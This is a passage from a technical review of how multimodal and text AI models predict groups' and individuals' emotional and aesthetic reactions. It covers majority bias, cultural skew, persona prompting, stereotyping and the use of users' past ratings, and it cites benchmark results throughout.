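| Mean entropy (people: 0.60 bits) | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Mean total variation distance | 0.20 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Mean Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.29 | 0 | 0.55 |

Model A matches the majority label on every picture and is wrong for every dissenter. Its accuracy against individuals' labels is also high, at 80%, but that average hides the difference between Ben and Carla, for whom it is right on every picture, and Emi, for whom it is right on only half. Accuracy on dissenters is not enough by itself either, because Model C is perfect for dissenters but wrong on more than half of the labels overall.

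Model B matches the group exactly, with the right entropy and zero distance, but it is wrong for dissenters 70% of the time. It answers "fear" 40% of the time for everyone, instead of giving that answer only for Dev and Emi. Entropy and distance can therefore show when a model gives the common answer more often than people do, which is the first form of the bias, but not whether it suits any particular person.

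To check for the second form, in which the model gives the common answer for a user known to differ, the researcher also adds information about Emi to the prompt and checks whether the model gets her two dissenting answers right. The researcher then runs a swap test, in which the model judges Emi's pictures using a prompt about another person, to see whether any improvement depends on the information about Emi.

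### How many people are enough

Five people are too few to identify the majority reliably. If 60% of a large population would feel excitement at the roller coaster and 40% fear, a random group of five would have a majority for fear 32% of the time. Two random groups of five from this population would differ by an average total variation distance of 0.24. Even a model that reproduced the population perfectly would therefore appear inaccurate when judged against five people.

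One safeguard is to collect more answers. Chen and colleagues collected 193 answers per image for a small sample before they built MultiEmo-Bench, which has 20 viewers per image. The votes of 20 people correlated at 0.84 with the votes of all 193. Another safeguard is to split the viewers into two random halves and measure how far apart their votes are, which gives a human figure to compare with the model's.

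It also helps to score a model that always gives one answer. A model that always guesses contentment would be right for most images in the two older collections where that emotion dominates, but for only 18% of the images in MultiEmo-Bench.

### What tests with images have found

The tests below, whether they use images or text alone, compare models with groups or with each other. None scores a model against the answers of identified people, so they bear on the first form of the bias but do not test the second.

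MultiEmo-Bench is closest to the question because it concerns evoked emotion. Chen and colleagues showed 11 models each image and asked them to rate, one emotion at a time, how much people would feel it, from 0 to 100. They took the highest-scoring emotion as the model's choice. GPT-5's choice matched the viewers' most popular emotion on 51.05% of the images, the highest rate of any model tested. The rate was 48.14% for GPT-5.1, 45.90% for GPT-4o, and 26.51% for Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest model.

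These figures cast some doubt on the claim that models answer as most people would. The prompt was about people in general, so the majority's answer was the correct one, but the best model missed it about half the time. Even allowing for the benchmark's large share of contested images, a model's conventional answer is often not the majority's answer for that image.

The researchers also compared the full set of eight scores with the viewers' votes. The correlation was 0.634 for GPT-4o and 0.631 for GPT-5, compared with 0.700 between two random halves of the viewers. On Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of numbers would have to shift to match another, the halves were 0.097 apart, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was 0.160 from the viewers. Part of that distance may be due to a difference in scales, because the models' scores describe how strongly people would feel something,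 while the votes count how many felt it. The correlations are less sensitive to this difference.

Chen and colleagues observed that GPT-5.1 often gave low scores to secondary emotions once it had identified a dominant one. GPT-4o, the older model, matched the votes better on five of eight measures. This would be expected if newer models concentrated more on the leading answer, but the margins are tiny (0.813 against 0.811 on one measure), and GPT-5-nano made the opposite error, giving high scores to more than four emotions for most images.

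Riedler and colleagues measured disagreement more directly, on a less subjective task. Annotators decided whether a photograph supported a statement, contradicted it or left the matter open. They had already judged the same statement against a written caption of the photograph. Five people judged each of 225 items in both versions, and the researchers compared their answers with the probabilities produced by 13 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

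The models' average total variation distance from the people ranged from 0.19 to 0.34 with captions and from 0.39 to 0.56 with photographs. The photographs made the models less like people, even though people disagreed with each other about equally in both versions. Some of the distance comes from having only five annotators, but that applies to captions as well and cannot explain the difference.

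The models' accuracy against the majority label also fell when they were given photographs, from 70–91% to 45–62%. They were particularly poor at recognizing that a photograph contradicted a statement. On those items, the best model was right 42% of the time and the worst 4%. Much of the mismatch therefore came from failing to recognize what most people saw, not from following the majority more closely.

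If a model captured where people disagree, it would spread its probabilities more widely on those items. Riedler and colleagues ranked the photographs by the model's entropy and by measures of human uncertainty, and the median correlation between the rankings was only 0.15. The people were seldom unsure. Even when they split three to two over a photograph, their average confidence was 4.8 on a six-point scale, which suggests that they firmly held different views.

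Collapse can also occur where no majority exists. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models to choose at random among equivalent options. Half of the 200 items used images, and each model answered every item 50 times at temperature 1 with reasoning off. The table gives the entropy of the models' answers to the English prompts, where 1 is a perfectly even spread.

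| Model | Image items | Text items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.68 | 0.78 |

In English, all seven models were more repetitive with images than with text. In Chinese, three of them were more repetitive with text, so the difference may depend on the wording as much as on the images.

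One item showed four roses that were identical except for a blur on the edge of one, too faint for a casual viewer to notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the blurred rose in 44 of 50 English trials and all 50 Chinese trials, while Doubao usually chose the rose beside it. No viewer's opinion could explain these preferences. In a test of emotions, a similar preference for a visual detail could be mistaken for an opinion about the picture.

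The benchmark has weaknesses as a measure of bias. Zheng and colleagues did not test people for comparison, and people also have favourites when asked to choose at random. Some items were not neutral. One showed a drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" over it and asked the model to name the animal, a question with a correct answer.

### Whose majority? Emotion judgements of art

The majority view can differ from place to place, so a model can match the majority in one place but not in another. *See It from My Perspective* (2024) tested this with paintings that English- and Chinese-speaking annotators had labelled with emotions, including some that one group found positive and the other negative. It kept only paintings on which at least three of a language's five annotators agreed, so it tested differences between groups but left out much of the disagreement within them.

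In *ArtECulture*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to 6,792 artworks, 44% of them non-Western, with labels from native speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic. Only 13.6% of the works had the same majority emotion in all three groups. The researchers told 16 models which group's reaction to predict and scored them against that group's majority label. In the main tests, each prompt was in the group's own language.

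| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.2% | 50.8% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2% | 51.3% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 41.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.6% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B after fine-tuning | 67.2% | 76.9% | 61.6% |

Without fine-tuning, all 16 models did best on English speakers' reactions, and nearly all did worst on Arabic speakers'. Models from 2026 still show the skew, and two pairs of successive releases suggest it is not shrinking. The gap between English and Arabic went from 19.4 percentage points in Gemini 3 Flash to 19.6 in Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 16.8 in Qwen3.5-27B to 19.6 in Qwen3.6-27B.

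A model might do worse on some groups because their reactions are harder to predict, rather than because it follows the majority. Fine-tuning helps to separate these explanations. After training on the dataset, Qwen3.6-27B predicted Chinese speakers' reactions far better than English speakers', so the original gap between those two groups came from what the model had not learned about Chinese viewers or about their labels in this dataset. Arabic speakers' reactions were still the hardest to predict after training, so some of that gap may come from the labels themselves.

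The language of the prompt can also affect accuracy. When Chen, Song and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B about Chinese viewers in English instead of Chinese, its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 49.6%, closing more than half of the gap with English viewers. Asking about Arabic speakers in English made almost no difference. A researcher who varies the group and the language together would therefore overstate the cultural bias for Chinese viewers but get about the right figure for Arabic speakers.

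The researchers attribute the pattern to English-centred habits from pretraining, but accuracy alone does not show that the models substituted English speakers' reactions for everyone else's. A more direct test would look only at works on which the groups disagree and count how often a model's wrong answer about Arabic speakers matched the English speakers' majority label.

### Tests with text only

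The best comparison with human answers comes from Parikh's census of one-word answers. For 20 of its categories, psychologists had already recorded which answer people gave first. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average and 36% of the people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. For trees, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of the people's.

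The 69% figure pools eight answers from each model, whereas each person counted once. So Parikh also gave each model one vote, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The leading answer then received 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% for people. The people were American undergraduates from around 2004 who had listed as many examples as they could, so the procedures were not identical. A broader sample of people would probably have disagreed more, which would widen the gap.

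The models agreed with each other far more than people do, but their most common answer matched people's in only 5 of those 14 categories. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, which the models gave in 2 of 820 answers. When asked for a fruit, 14% of people thought first of an orange, which the models gave in 3 of 828 answers.

Parikh found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers over successive releases, while several of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models gave less conventional ones. There was no clear overall trend once small and large models were separated. The census includes models as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which are newer than any tested in the image studies above.

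Accuracy against the majority label can be misleading on tasks closer to opinion. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) asked four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters whether posts were hateful, offensive or abusive, using datasets that kept several annotators' votes. On 168 tweets about Brexit, one DeepSeek model reached 89.28% accuracy against the majority label with an ordinary prompt, but its macro F1, which gives both answers equal weight, was only 47.16%. A model that answered "no" to every tweet would get almost exactly the same scores.

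When the prompt told the model to consider several perspectives, its majority accuracy did not change, but its macro F1 rose to 64.93% and its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the annotators' votes fell from 0.36 to 0.19.

Muscato and colleagues also asked the models to generate the annotators' votes, either as proportions or as a list with one vote per annotator. The models kept returning the same few splits, such as 90/10 and 80/20, or lists in which every annotator agreed. These are small models from before mid-2025. The researchers scored the lists as proportions, so the test did not show whether a model could predict any particular annotator's vote.

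*Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter models with one positive and one negative example added to the prompt. On a sarcasm task, the examples raised Qwen-3's accuracy against the majority label from 48.5% to 55.8%, but they also increased its distance from the proportions of annotators who chose each answer, from 0.42 to 0.45. With two possible answers, this distance equals total variation.

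Fine-tuning the same model on majority labels raised its accuracy to 84.4% and reduced the distance to 0.22. Also training it to give reasons and a confidence score left accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.0%, but reduced the distance to 0.16. Two models can therefore have similar accuracy on majority labels but differ considerably in how well they represent disagreement.

### The dispute over homogeneity

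Some of the best-known evidence that different models give similar answers is weaker than it first appeared. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared open-ended replies from many models by converting each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Replies with similar meanings have a cosine similarity near 1. Even with sampling meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs of replies to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8, while replies to different prompts typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

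Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy because any two sensible replies to one prompt share a topic and a format, and so resemble each other more than replies to unrelated prompts. The researchers instead compared replies to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

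Much of the measured similarity therefore came from responses answering the same question, but not all of it, since the original pairs exceeded the threshold two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found considerable concentration when they counted ideas instead of measuring similarity. In their own sample of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river.

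Their other objection is that nobody had asked people the same questions. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so frequent river comparisons could accurately reflect human habit. The researchers tried to collect human replies in a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use the results. Parikh's census avoids both objections because it matches exact words and compares them with answers that people gave long before chatbots existed.

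Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether prompts could increase variety. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable replies. However, the share of replies that could not be classified roughly doubled, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

The objection about human baselines also applies to images. MultiEmo-Bench includes human reactions, but its models predicted how people would feel instead of repeatedly choosing an emotion of their own. The experiment with random choices did collect repeated answers from models, but it had no human participants. Neither gives a figure for images comparable to the 69% against 36% for words, so we don't know how large the first form of the bias is when models judge the emotions an image evokes.

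## Describing the user in the prompt

The simplest way to make a fixed model judge as one person would is to tell it about that person. A persona prompt describes the user by traits such as age, gender, education or personality, and then asks for the judgement. For the photograph of a storm at sea, it might read:

> A 34-year-old woman with a university degree is looking at this photograph. She has no training in art but a strong interest in it. On a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly), she gave herself 6 for "anxious, easily upset". Which emotion does the photograph evoke in her? Choose one of these eight.

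The traits in this example come from the prompt template in *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset for predicting how beautiful a particular person will find an image. The template's 17 blanks cover age, gender, education and nationality; training and interest in three visual fields; and answers to seven personality statements. A new user can fill them in by answering a short questionnaire, so the method can be used for someone who has never rated a picture.

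A prompt can ask the model to predict a person's ratings or to play that person. The template in *XPASS-Vis* casts the model as a researcher who predicts the ratings of "a specific individual". *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* (da Silva, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) instead used the instruction "You are this person. You are NOT an AI." A model playing an anxious woman may show anxiety in every answer, whereas a good forecaster would allow for the fact that many anxious women enjoy pictures of storms.

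The number of traits matters too. Two genders, five age bands and five levels of education make 50 combinations. The seven personality answers in *XPASS-Vis*, each on a seven-point scale, make more than 800,000 ($7^7$). Almost nobody in the training data will match a profile that detailed, so the model has to combine what it has learned about individual traits.

### What a trait can tell the model

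Even a model that knew exactly how each group reacts could gain little from a single trait. Suppose again that 70% of viewers feel awe at the storm and 30% feel fear, and that half the viewers are women. Let $t$ stand for the trait. The best accuracy that anyone can reach by knowing it is

$$A = \sum_t P(t)\,\max_y P(y\mid x,t),$$

because the best guess for each group is that group's most common answer.

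If 60% of women and 80% of men feel awe, the genders differ considerably, but "awe" is the best guess for both and accuracy stays at 70%. If the figures are 45% and 95%, the best guess for women becomes "fear" and accuracy rises to 75%. The model is then wrong for the 45% of women who felt awe, because it predicts the majority response among women instead of the majority response among all viewers.

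The same limit applies to ratings. Suppose men rate a photograph 3.2 on average and women 3.6, and ratings within each gender have a variance of 1. The difference between the averages adds only 0.04 to the total variance, so knowing a viewer's gender reduces the squared error of the best guess by about 4%.

Describing the user can make answers less accurate if the model relies on a stereotype. Suppose 60% of women and 80% of men feel awe, but the model has learned that women are fearful and answers "fear" for all of them. It is right for 40% of women and 80% of men, or 60% overall, which is ten points worse than if the prompt had left gender out. The answers look personalized because they vary between users, but they are less accurate, so stereotyping is a failure of personalization as well as a question of fairness.

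### Testing personas on groups of viewers

*AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) tested how naming a user's trait in the prompt changes a model's answers, and whether it brings them closer to the answers of people with that trait. The study used 31,220 images from PARA, a collection rated by 438 people, and 19 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16 open models.

Each model did three tasks. In the perception task it judged technical qualities such as sharpness and lighting, and in the assessment task it judged overall appeal. Both tasks used the answers positive, normal and negative, so the researchers divided the 1-to-5 human ratings into three equal bands. In the empathy task, the model chose which of eight emotions the image "evokes or conveys to you", a wording that again fails to separate the emotion a viewer feels from the emotion the image shows. The persona was an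 opening phrase, "As a [demographic]", which named a gender, one of five age bands between 18 and 40, or one of five levels of education.

Two of the scores measure disparity, meaning how much the answers change with the persona. Identity Frequency Disparity (IFD) compares how often each answer appears for each group:

$$\mathrm{IFD} = \frac{1}{n_\Phi n_O}\sum_{k}\sum_{G}\sum_{g\in G}\left|p_{g,k}-p_{G,k}\right|.$$

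Here $p_{g,k}$ is the share of answer $k$ when the prompt names group $g$, and $p_{G,k}$ is its share over all groups in the same category, such as both genders. The sum is divided by the number of categories, $n_\Phi$, and the number of possible answers, $n_O$. If a model answers "fear" for 30% of pictures when prompted as a woman and 10% when prompted as a man, the overall share is 20% and each gender adds 0.1 to the sum.

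Normalized Representation Disparity (NRD) looks within each type of image $m$, such as portraits or night scenes:

$$\mathrm{NRD} = \frac{1}{n_O}\sum_k\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_G}\sum_{g}\sum_m\left(q_{g,k,m}-\frac{1}{n_G}\right)^2}.$$

Here $q_{g,k,m}$ is the proportion of a given answer that came from prompts naming group $g$, such as the proportion of all "fear" answers to night scenes, and $n_G$ is the number of groups. With two genders, each should account for half of those answers.

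Both scores are zero for a model that ignores the persona completely. They treat any difference between groups as bias, even one that matches a real difference between people. Li, Po and colleagues therefore added an alignment score, which compares the model's answers with those of real raters:

$$\mathrm{AAS}(g) = S(g)-\bar S,\qquad S(g) = 1-\mathrm{JS}.$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's answers and the group's, and $\bar S$ is the average similarity over the groups in a category. Subtracting the average makes the score relative, so one gender scores higher even if the model matches both almost equally well.

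Without a persona, 17 of the 19 models agreed more with women than with men on each of the three tasks. On the assessment task, 17 models also agreed most with people aged 22 to 25, and 17 agreed most with people who had been to university. When the prompt stated a gender, most models still agreed more with women on the perception (15) and assessment (14) tasks, but 17 agreed more with men on the emotion task.

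That reversal seems to come more from worse predictions of women than from better predictions of men. Among the 15 models with published changes in similarity, stating the gender lowered the similarity to women in 13 and to men in 6. The table shows five of these models.

| Model | Change in similarity to men | Change in similarity to women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.040 | −0.075 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.118 | −0.117 |
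| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.027 | −0.378 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.029 | +0.020 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | −0.016 | −0.032 |

An effective persona prompt would raise both columns, as it did slightly for the two Qwen models. Naming the gender made most of the other models worse at matching women's emotional reactions. Stereotyping is a likely reason. Li, Po and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted fear more often for women, younger people and people with less schooling.

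The researchers conclude that larger models are less biased. In the InternVL2.5 family, IFD fell steadily as the models grew from 1 to 38 billion parameters. On a second dataset, of artworks, it fell from 0.47 at 2 billion parameters to 0.20 at 38 billion. But NRD on the artworks rose between the two largest models for age, gender, region and education, so whether bias falls with size depends on which score is used. A model can also lower its IFD by responding less to the persona, so a lower IFD is an improvement only if alignment improves too.

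All 19 models are now several generations old. The study also compares models' answers with those of groups, so it cannot show whether a persona prompt helps any one person. A model could match the typical answer of women aged 22 to 25 on every photograph and still often mispredict the answers of a particular 24-year-old woman.

### Whether the rater pool explains the default

The make-up of the rater pool is a simpler explanation for the models' default agreement with young, university-educated women than the views the models absorbed in training, because a large group's typical answer is less noisy than a small group's.

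According to *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), PARA has about 25 ratings per image. Suppose 15 women and 9 men rate each picture, and 60% of each gender would say "awe" while the rest would say "fear". A model that always says "awe" would match the women's majority 79% of the time and the men's 73%, even though their tastes are identical. The researchers compared all 19 models with the same human labels, so an imbalance like this would shift all their results in the same direction.

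Li, Po and colleagues do not report how many of the 438 raters were women, students or in their early twenties, so the explanation remains open. In the second dataset, five of seven models agreed most with Europeans, and five agreed most with people with a bachelor's degree. If those were also the largest groups of raters, that result has the same problem. Drawing equal numbers of raters from each group and recomputing the scores would help settle the question.

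The reversal on the emotion task must have come from the models rather than the rater pool, because the human labels were the same whether or not the prompt stated a gender.

### New reasons for the same judgement

A persona can also change a model's explanation of its judgement while hardly changing its description of the image. da Silva and colleagues gave two small open models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, 50 photographs of city scenes and 24 personas. The personas combined gender, low or high income, conservative or progressive politics, and one of three personality types. Each model judged every photograph 50 times per persona, producing about 60,000 annotations. Each annotation included a rating from negative to positive, a caption, a few tags from a fixed list and a sentence justifying the rating.

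The researchers turned the captions and justifications into embeddings and compared pairs written for the same photograph. They measured how much more similar two texts were when the personas shared a trait than when they differed on it.

| Trait | Captions, Qwen3-VL | Justifications, Qwen3-VL | Captions, Gemma 4 | Justifications, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.101 |
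| Politics | 0.007 | 0.044 | 0.009 | 0.056 |
| Personality | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.063 |
| Gender | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

The captions were very similar for all personas, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, but the justifications varied much more. Random sampling does not explain the difference. When the researchers set the temperature to zero and changed only the persona's income, Qwen3-VL's caption stayed identical for 24 of the 50 photographs, but its justification changed for every one.

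The instructions partly explain this, though, because the prompt told the models to write the caption "independently of your persona" and the justification "in YOUR voice". da Silva and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some justifications may just repeat words from the persona. They also cite their earlier finding that ratings varied little between personas. Together, these results suggest that a persona prompt may give users explanations that sound like them but much the same judgements as everyone else.

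Gender had the smallest effect here, but in *AesBiasBench* it was a major influence on the emotion task. The two studies used different tasks and different prompts. Gender may matter less when the prompt also includes the user's income and politics than when it is the only detail about the user.

The experiment had no human participants, so it cannot show whether people on low incomes see these streets as the models' low-income personas did. Running one persona 50 times is also not equivalent to asking 50 people, because every run uses the same description and the runs differ only by chance.

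*Persona-E²*, the text-only dataset of emotional responses, includes a related experiment in which models were told how a person had felt about an event and asked to explain why. One prompt left out personality, a second gave the person's Myers-Briggs type (one of 16 categories), and a third gave scores on the Big Five traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Five reviewers then compared the three explanations. For GPT-5.1, they picked the Big Five version as the most consistent with the person 79% of the time and as the most plausible 70% of the time.

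The margins are impressive, but the model was given the answer, and the Big Five prompt told it to name the traits that played a role. The test therefore measures how convincingly the model explains a known emotion. Someone who judged a persona prompt by its explanations could easily overrate it.

### Words or a picture of the person

Because the models accept images, a prompt could include a picture of the user instead of a written description. Broomfield, Sharma and Kumar (2025), in *A Thousand Words or An Image*, tested both approaches with 40 invented personas, such as a 35-year-old chef from Paris. They presented each persona in four ways: a detailed written description, a generated picture, the picture with a short line of text beside it, and the picture with that line printed inside it. Five models answered 60 questions in character. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which was also one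 of the five, then scored the replies from 1 to 5.

The written description usually did best. In a direct comparison with the other three versions, a judging model chose it for at least 94% of the questions for each of the four models compared. Some of this advantage probably comes from its detail, since it was much longer than the single line.

Consistency with the persona was an exception. GPT-4o averaged 3.0 with the picture alone, 3.2 with the line beside it, 3.4 with the full description and 3.9 with the line printed inside the picture. GPT-4o mini and Pixtral 12B also scored highest with the printed line, so the models evidently made better use of text in the picture than of the image of the person.

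This experiment tests how well a model plays a character, though, and a model can sound like a Parisian chef without being able to predict which photographs a particular chef finds beautiful. A portrait can show age and clothing, but it also leaves out much that might matter for such a judgement, such as a fear of deep water.

*Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements of Politeness*, a 2025 workshop paper by Kamruzzaman and Kim, comes closer to the question by using real raters' answers. They asked four open models how polite or offensive a written comment would seem to someone of a given race and gender. The prompt either named the group, as in "a White man", or showed a face from a standard set of photographs. They compared the models' answers with about 25,000 individual ratings of politeness and 13,000 of offensiveness.

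The measure of agreement was a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalizes large errors more than small ones. Adding race and gender usually did not improve agreement over a prompt with no information about the rater, and sometimes reduced it. The face belonged to a randomly chosen person of the same race and gender, so neither version distinguished one White man from another.

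The words produced stronger stereotypes than the faces did. When the prompt named a Black rater, Gemma 3 was much more likely to answer "not polite at all" or "very offensive" than when it named an Asian or White one. These gaps were smaller with faces but did not disappear. The models identified Asian, Black and White faces correctly at least 76% of the time, so a failure to recognize race does not explain the smaller gaps.

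In *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern for emotions. They asked four models what a person would feel in each of 2,100 situations, such as learning that a friend was spreading rumours. When race and gender were given in words, the models attributed anger to Black people about 40% more often than to Asian people. They generally attributed anger and frustration to men, and fear to women. When the models were given only faces, the differences between races were smaller.

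The two papers use different standards for a fair model. Kamruzzaman and colleagues hold that the emotion should not change with race or gender when neither matters to the situation. Kamruzzaman and Kim hold that the model should match what raters from each group said. Only the second standard can show whether a persona prompt personalizes, because it allows for real differences between groups and penalizes invented ones.

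### What richer profiles add

Race or gender alone describes a person poorly, and a richer profile should do better because weak clues add up. Suppose each of four traits is 1.3 times as common among viewers who felt fear at the storm as among those who felt awe. Any one trait raises the probability of fear from 30% to only 36%, so the best guess remains "awe". If the traits are independent within each set of viewers, all four together multiply the odds of fear by $1.3^4$, or about 2.9, which raises the probability to 55% and should switch the answer to "fear".

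Real traits overlap, so they add less than this. Someone with formal training in art is probably also interested in it, and a model that counts both traits in full will be too confident. Traits closely related to the judgement should also help more than general ones. For example, a fear of deep water should be more useful than a general trait for predicting how someone judges the storm.

People's responses seem to vary with personality. For *Persona-E²*, 36 people took personality questionnaires and reported their emotional reaction to each of 3,111 written events. The researchers sorted the participants into six clusters by their Big Five scores. Agreement on the leading emotion was 49% to 61% within clusters and 35% to 43% outside them.

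Some of that gap may come from group size, because the most common answer tends to take up a larger share of a smaller group. The researchers say they equalized group sizes in the main comparison. In a further check, the average advantage over the whole group rose from 10 points with three clusters to 23 with nine, though chance could explain part of that rise. The study also had few raters, all from China and aged 18 to 25.

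To test whether models can use this information, the researchers selected events on which the personality groups reacted consistently but differently from each other, where a profile should help most. They asked five models to predict the emotion with no personality information in the prompt, with Big Five scores, and with the scores plus an instruction to think step by step. The table shows how often each model's first choice among seven possible answers was right.

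| Model | No personality | Big Five | Big Five, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 29% | 27% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20% | 28% | 25% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 22% | 20% | 22% |

The researchers conclude that elaborate prompts help large models and overwhelm small ones. The figures support this only weakly, since Qwen3, one of the small models, gained the most, and GPT-5.1 did slightly worse with the plain profile. The scores appear to rest on about 100 events, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance. GPT-5.1's top two choices are more encouraging, as they included the right emotion 49% of the time without the profile and 56% with it. But on 100 randomly chosen events, the profile made almost no difference.

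Other studies of text found more benefit from profiles. Kamruzzaman and Kim cite a study by Beck and colleagues in which describing the rater improved results by up to eight percentage points, though the effect varied widely with the wording, the model and the dataset. A profile of 47 variables also improved results on *iNews*, a dataset of readers' reactions to news.

A persona prompt can therefore perform poorly either because the profile contains little information about the judgement or because the model uses it poorly. Better prompts or training can fix only the second problem. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Zero-shot Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Profile-aware Multimodal LLM*, work on that problem for users who have no past ratings. Their system, P-MLLM, keeps a language model's parameters fixed and adds modules that control how image information enters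 it, with the user's profile as context. This goes beyond per-user prompting because the added modules change the model itself. But the profile is still all that distinguishes users, so two people with the same profile would get the same predicted rating for an image.

The predictor in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* takes in age, gender, education and experience with art. It also learns a separate set of numbers for each user to capture preferences "not explained by demographics alone". Those numbers can come only from the person's own judgements. For a new user, the researchers replace them with 15 to 25 images that the person has already rated.

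## Using the user's own past ratings and interviews

A person's past answers can be more informative than a list of traits. Suppose a user once reported that a photograph of a deep, still lake frightened her. If 60% of the viewers who feel fear at the storm also felt fear at the lake, compared with 15% of those who feel awe, her answer multiplies the odds of fear by four, from 3:7 to 12:7. The probability of fear is then 63%, and "fear" becomes the best guess. In the earlier example, four independent traits raised the probability to only 55%. Her reaction to a bowl of fruit would probably be equally common in both groups, so it wouldn't change the odds.

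A model can use such answers in three ways. Few-shot examples are items the user has already judged, placed in the prompt with the user's answers. With $n$ of them, the model's probabilities become

$$P_\theta(y \mid x, p, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, y_n).$$

A written profile is a short summary of the user's taste that replaces the examples. A model can write it from past ratings or an interview. Fine-tuning instead uses the user's answers as training data.

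If the prompt includes examples of the user's past responses, the model has to process them again for every new judgement. A profile summarizing those responses is short, and the user can read and correct it, but it leaves out some details. Fine-tuning requires a separate version of some of the model's parameters for each user.

### How much depends on the person

For *iNews*, Hu and Collier (2025) recruited 291 people in the UK and showed each about 50 Facebook news posts from 2024. The raters saw screenshots, which typically combined a headline with an image, and reported how they felt, including their arousal from 1 (very calm) to 7 (very active). They also completed a questionnaire on their background, politics, news habits and personality. The dataset has 2,899 posts, each rated by about five people on average.

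Hu and Collier then used regression to estimate how much of the variance in arousal ratings different factors explain.

| Factors in the regression | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| The post | 13.1% |
| The post and 47 persona variables | 28.6% |
| The post and the rater's identity | 31.7% |
| The post, the persona variables and three standard ratings | 32.8% |
| The post, the persona variables and the rater's identity | 37.7% |

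Identity here means a separate adjustment for each rater, whatever the reason that rater gives high or low ratings. It explains an additional 18.6 percentage points of the variation in ratings, more than the post itself explains. The relative contributions of rater and post would probably be different for valence, on which the raters agreed much more.

The persona variables seem to account for most of the additional variance that identity explains, but this probably overstates their contribution. Identity should already cover every stable trait, yet adding the persona variables to it raises the explained variance from 31.7% to 37.7%. Hu and Collier attribute such gains partly to the regression's cautious estimates of identity effects. Overfitting may also contribute, since the regression fits 47 variables, many with several answer options, to only 291 people. No single variable explained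 more than about 1% of the variance.

The best argument for asking people to judge sample texts comes from three short texts that every rater also judged. Adding those ratings to the persona variables raised the explained variance by 4.2 points, but more than 60% of the variance remained unexplained in every version. Some of that comes from how a particular person reacts to a particular post, which a good model might predict, and some is unpredictable noise.

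### Putting examples in the prompt

To test whether models can use this information, Hu and Collier picked 30 raters, set aside 32 posts from each as possible examples, and asked models to predict the other 579 arousal ratings. The models received each post either as a screenshot or as text in which Gemini 1.5 Pro described the image. The persona prompt listed the rater's answers to the questionnaire. The table gives results for prompts with no examples. Mean error is the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings.

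| Model and input | Exactly right, no persona | Exactly right, persona | Mean error, no persona | Mean error, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, text | 29.4% | 36.4% | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, image | 37.0% | 39.6% | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, text | 31.4% | 27.5% | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o, image | 35.4% | 36.8% | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Hu and Collier conclude that persona information consistently improves predictions, but it made GPT-4o's predictions worse with text. All four versions came within one point of the rating at least 74% of the time, but the researchers point out that always guessing the average would probably do about as well.

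They then added examples, using only Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows how often it was exactly right.

| Examples | Text | Text and persona | Image | Image and persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 39.6% |
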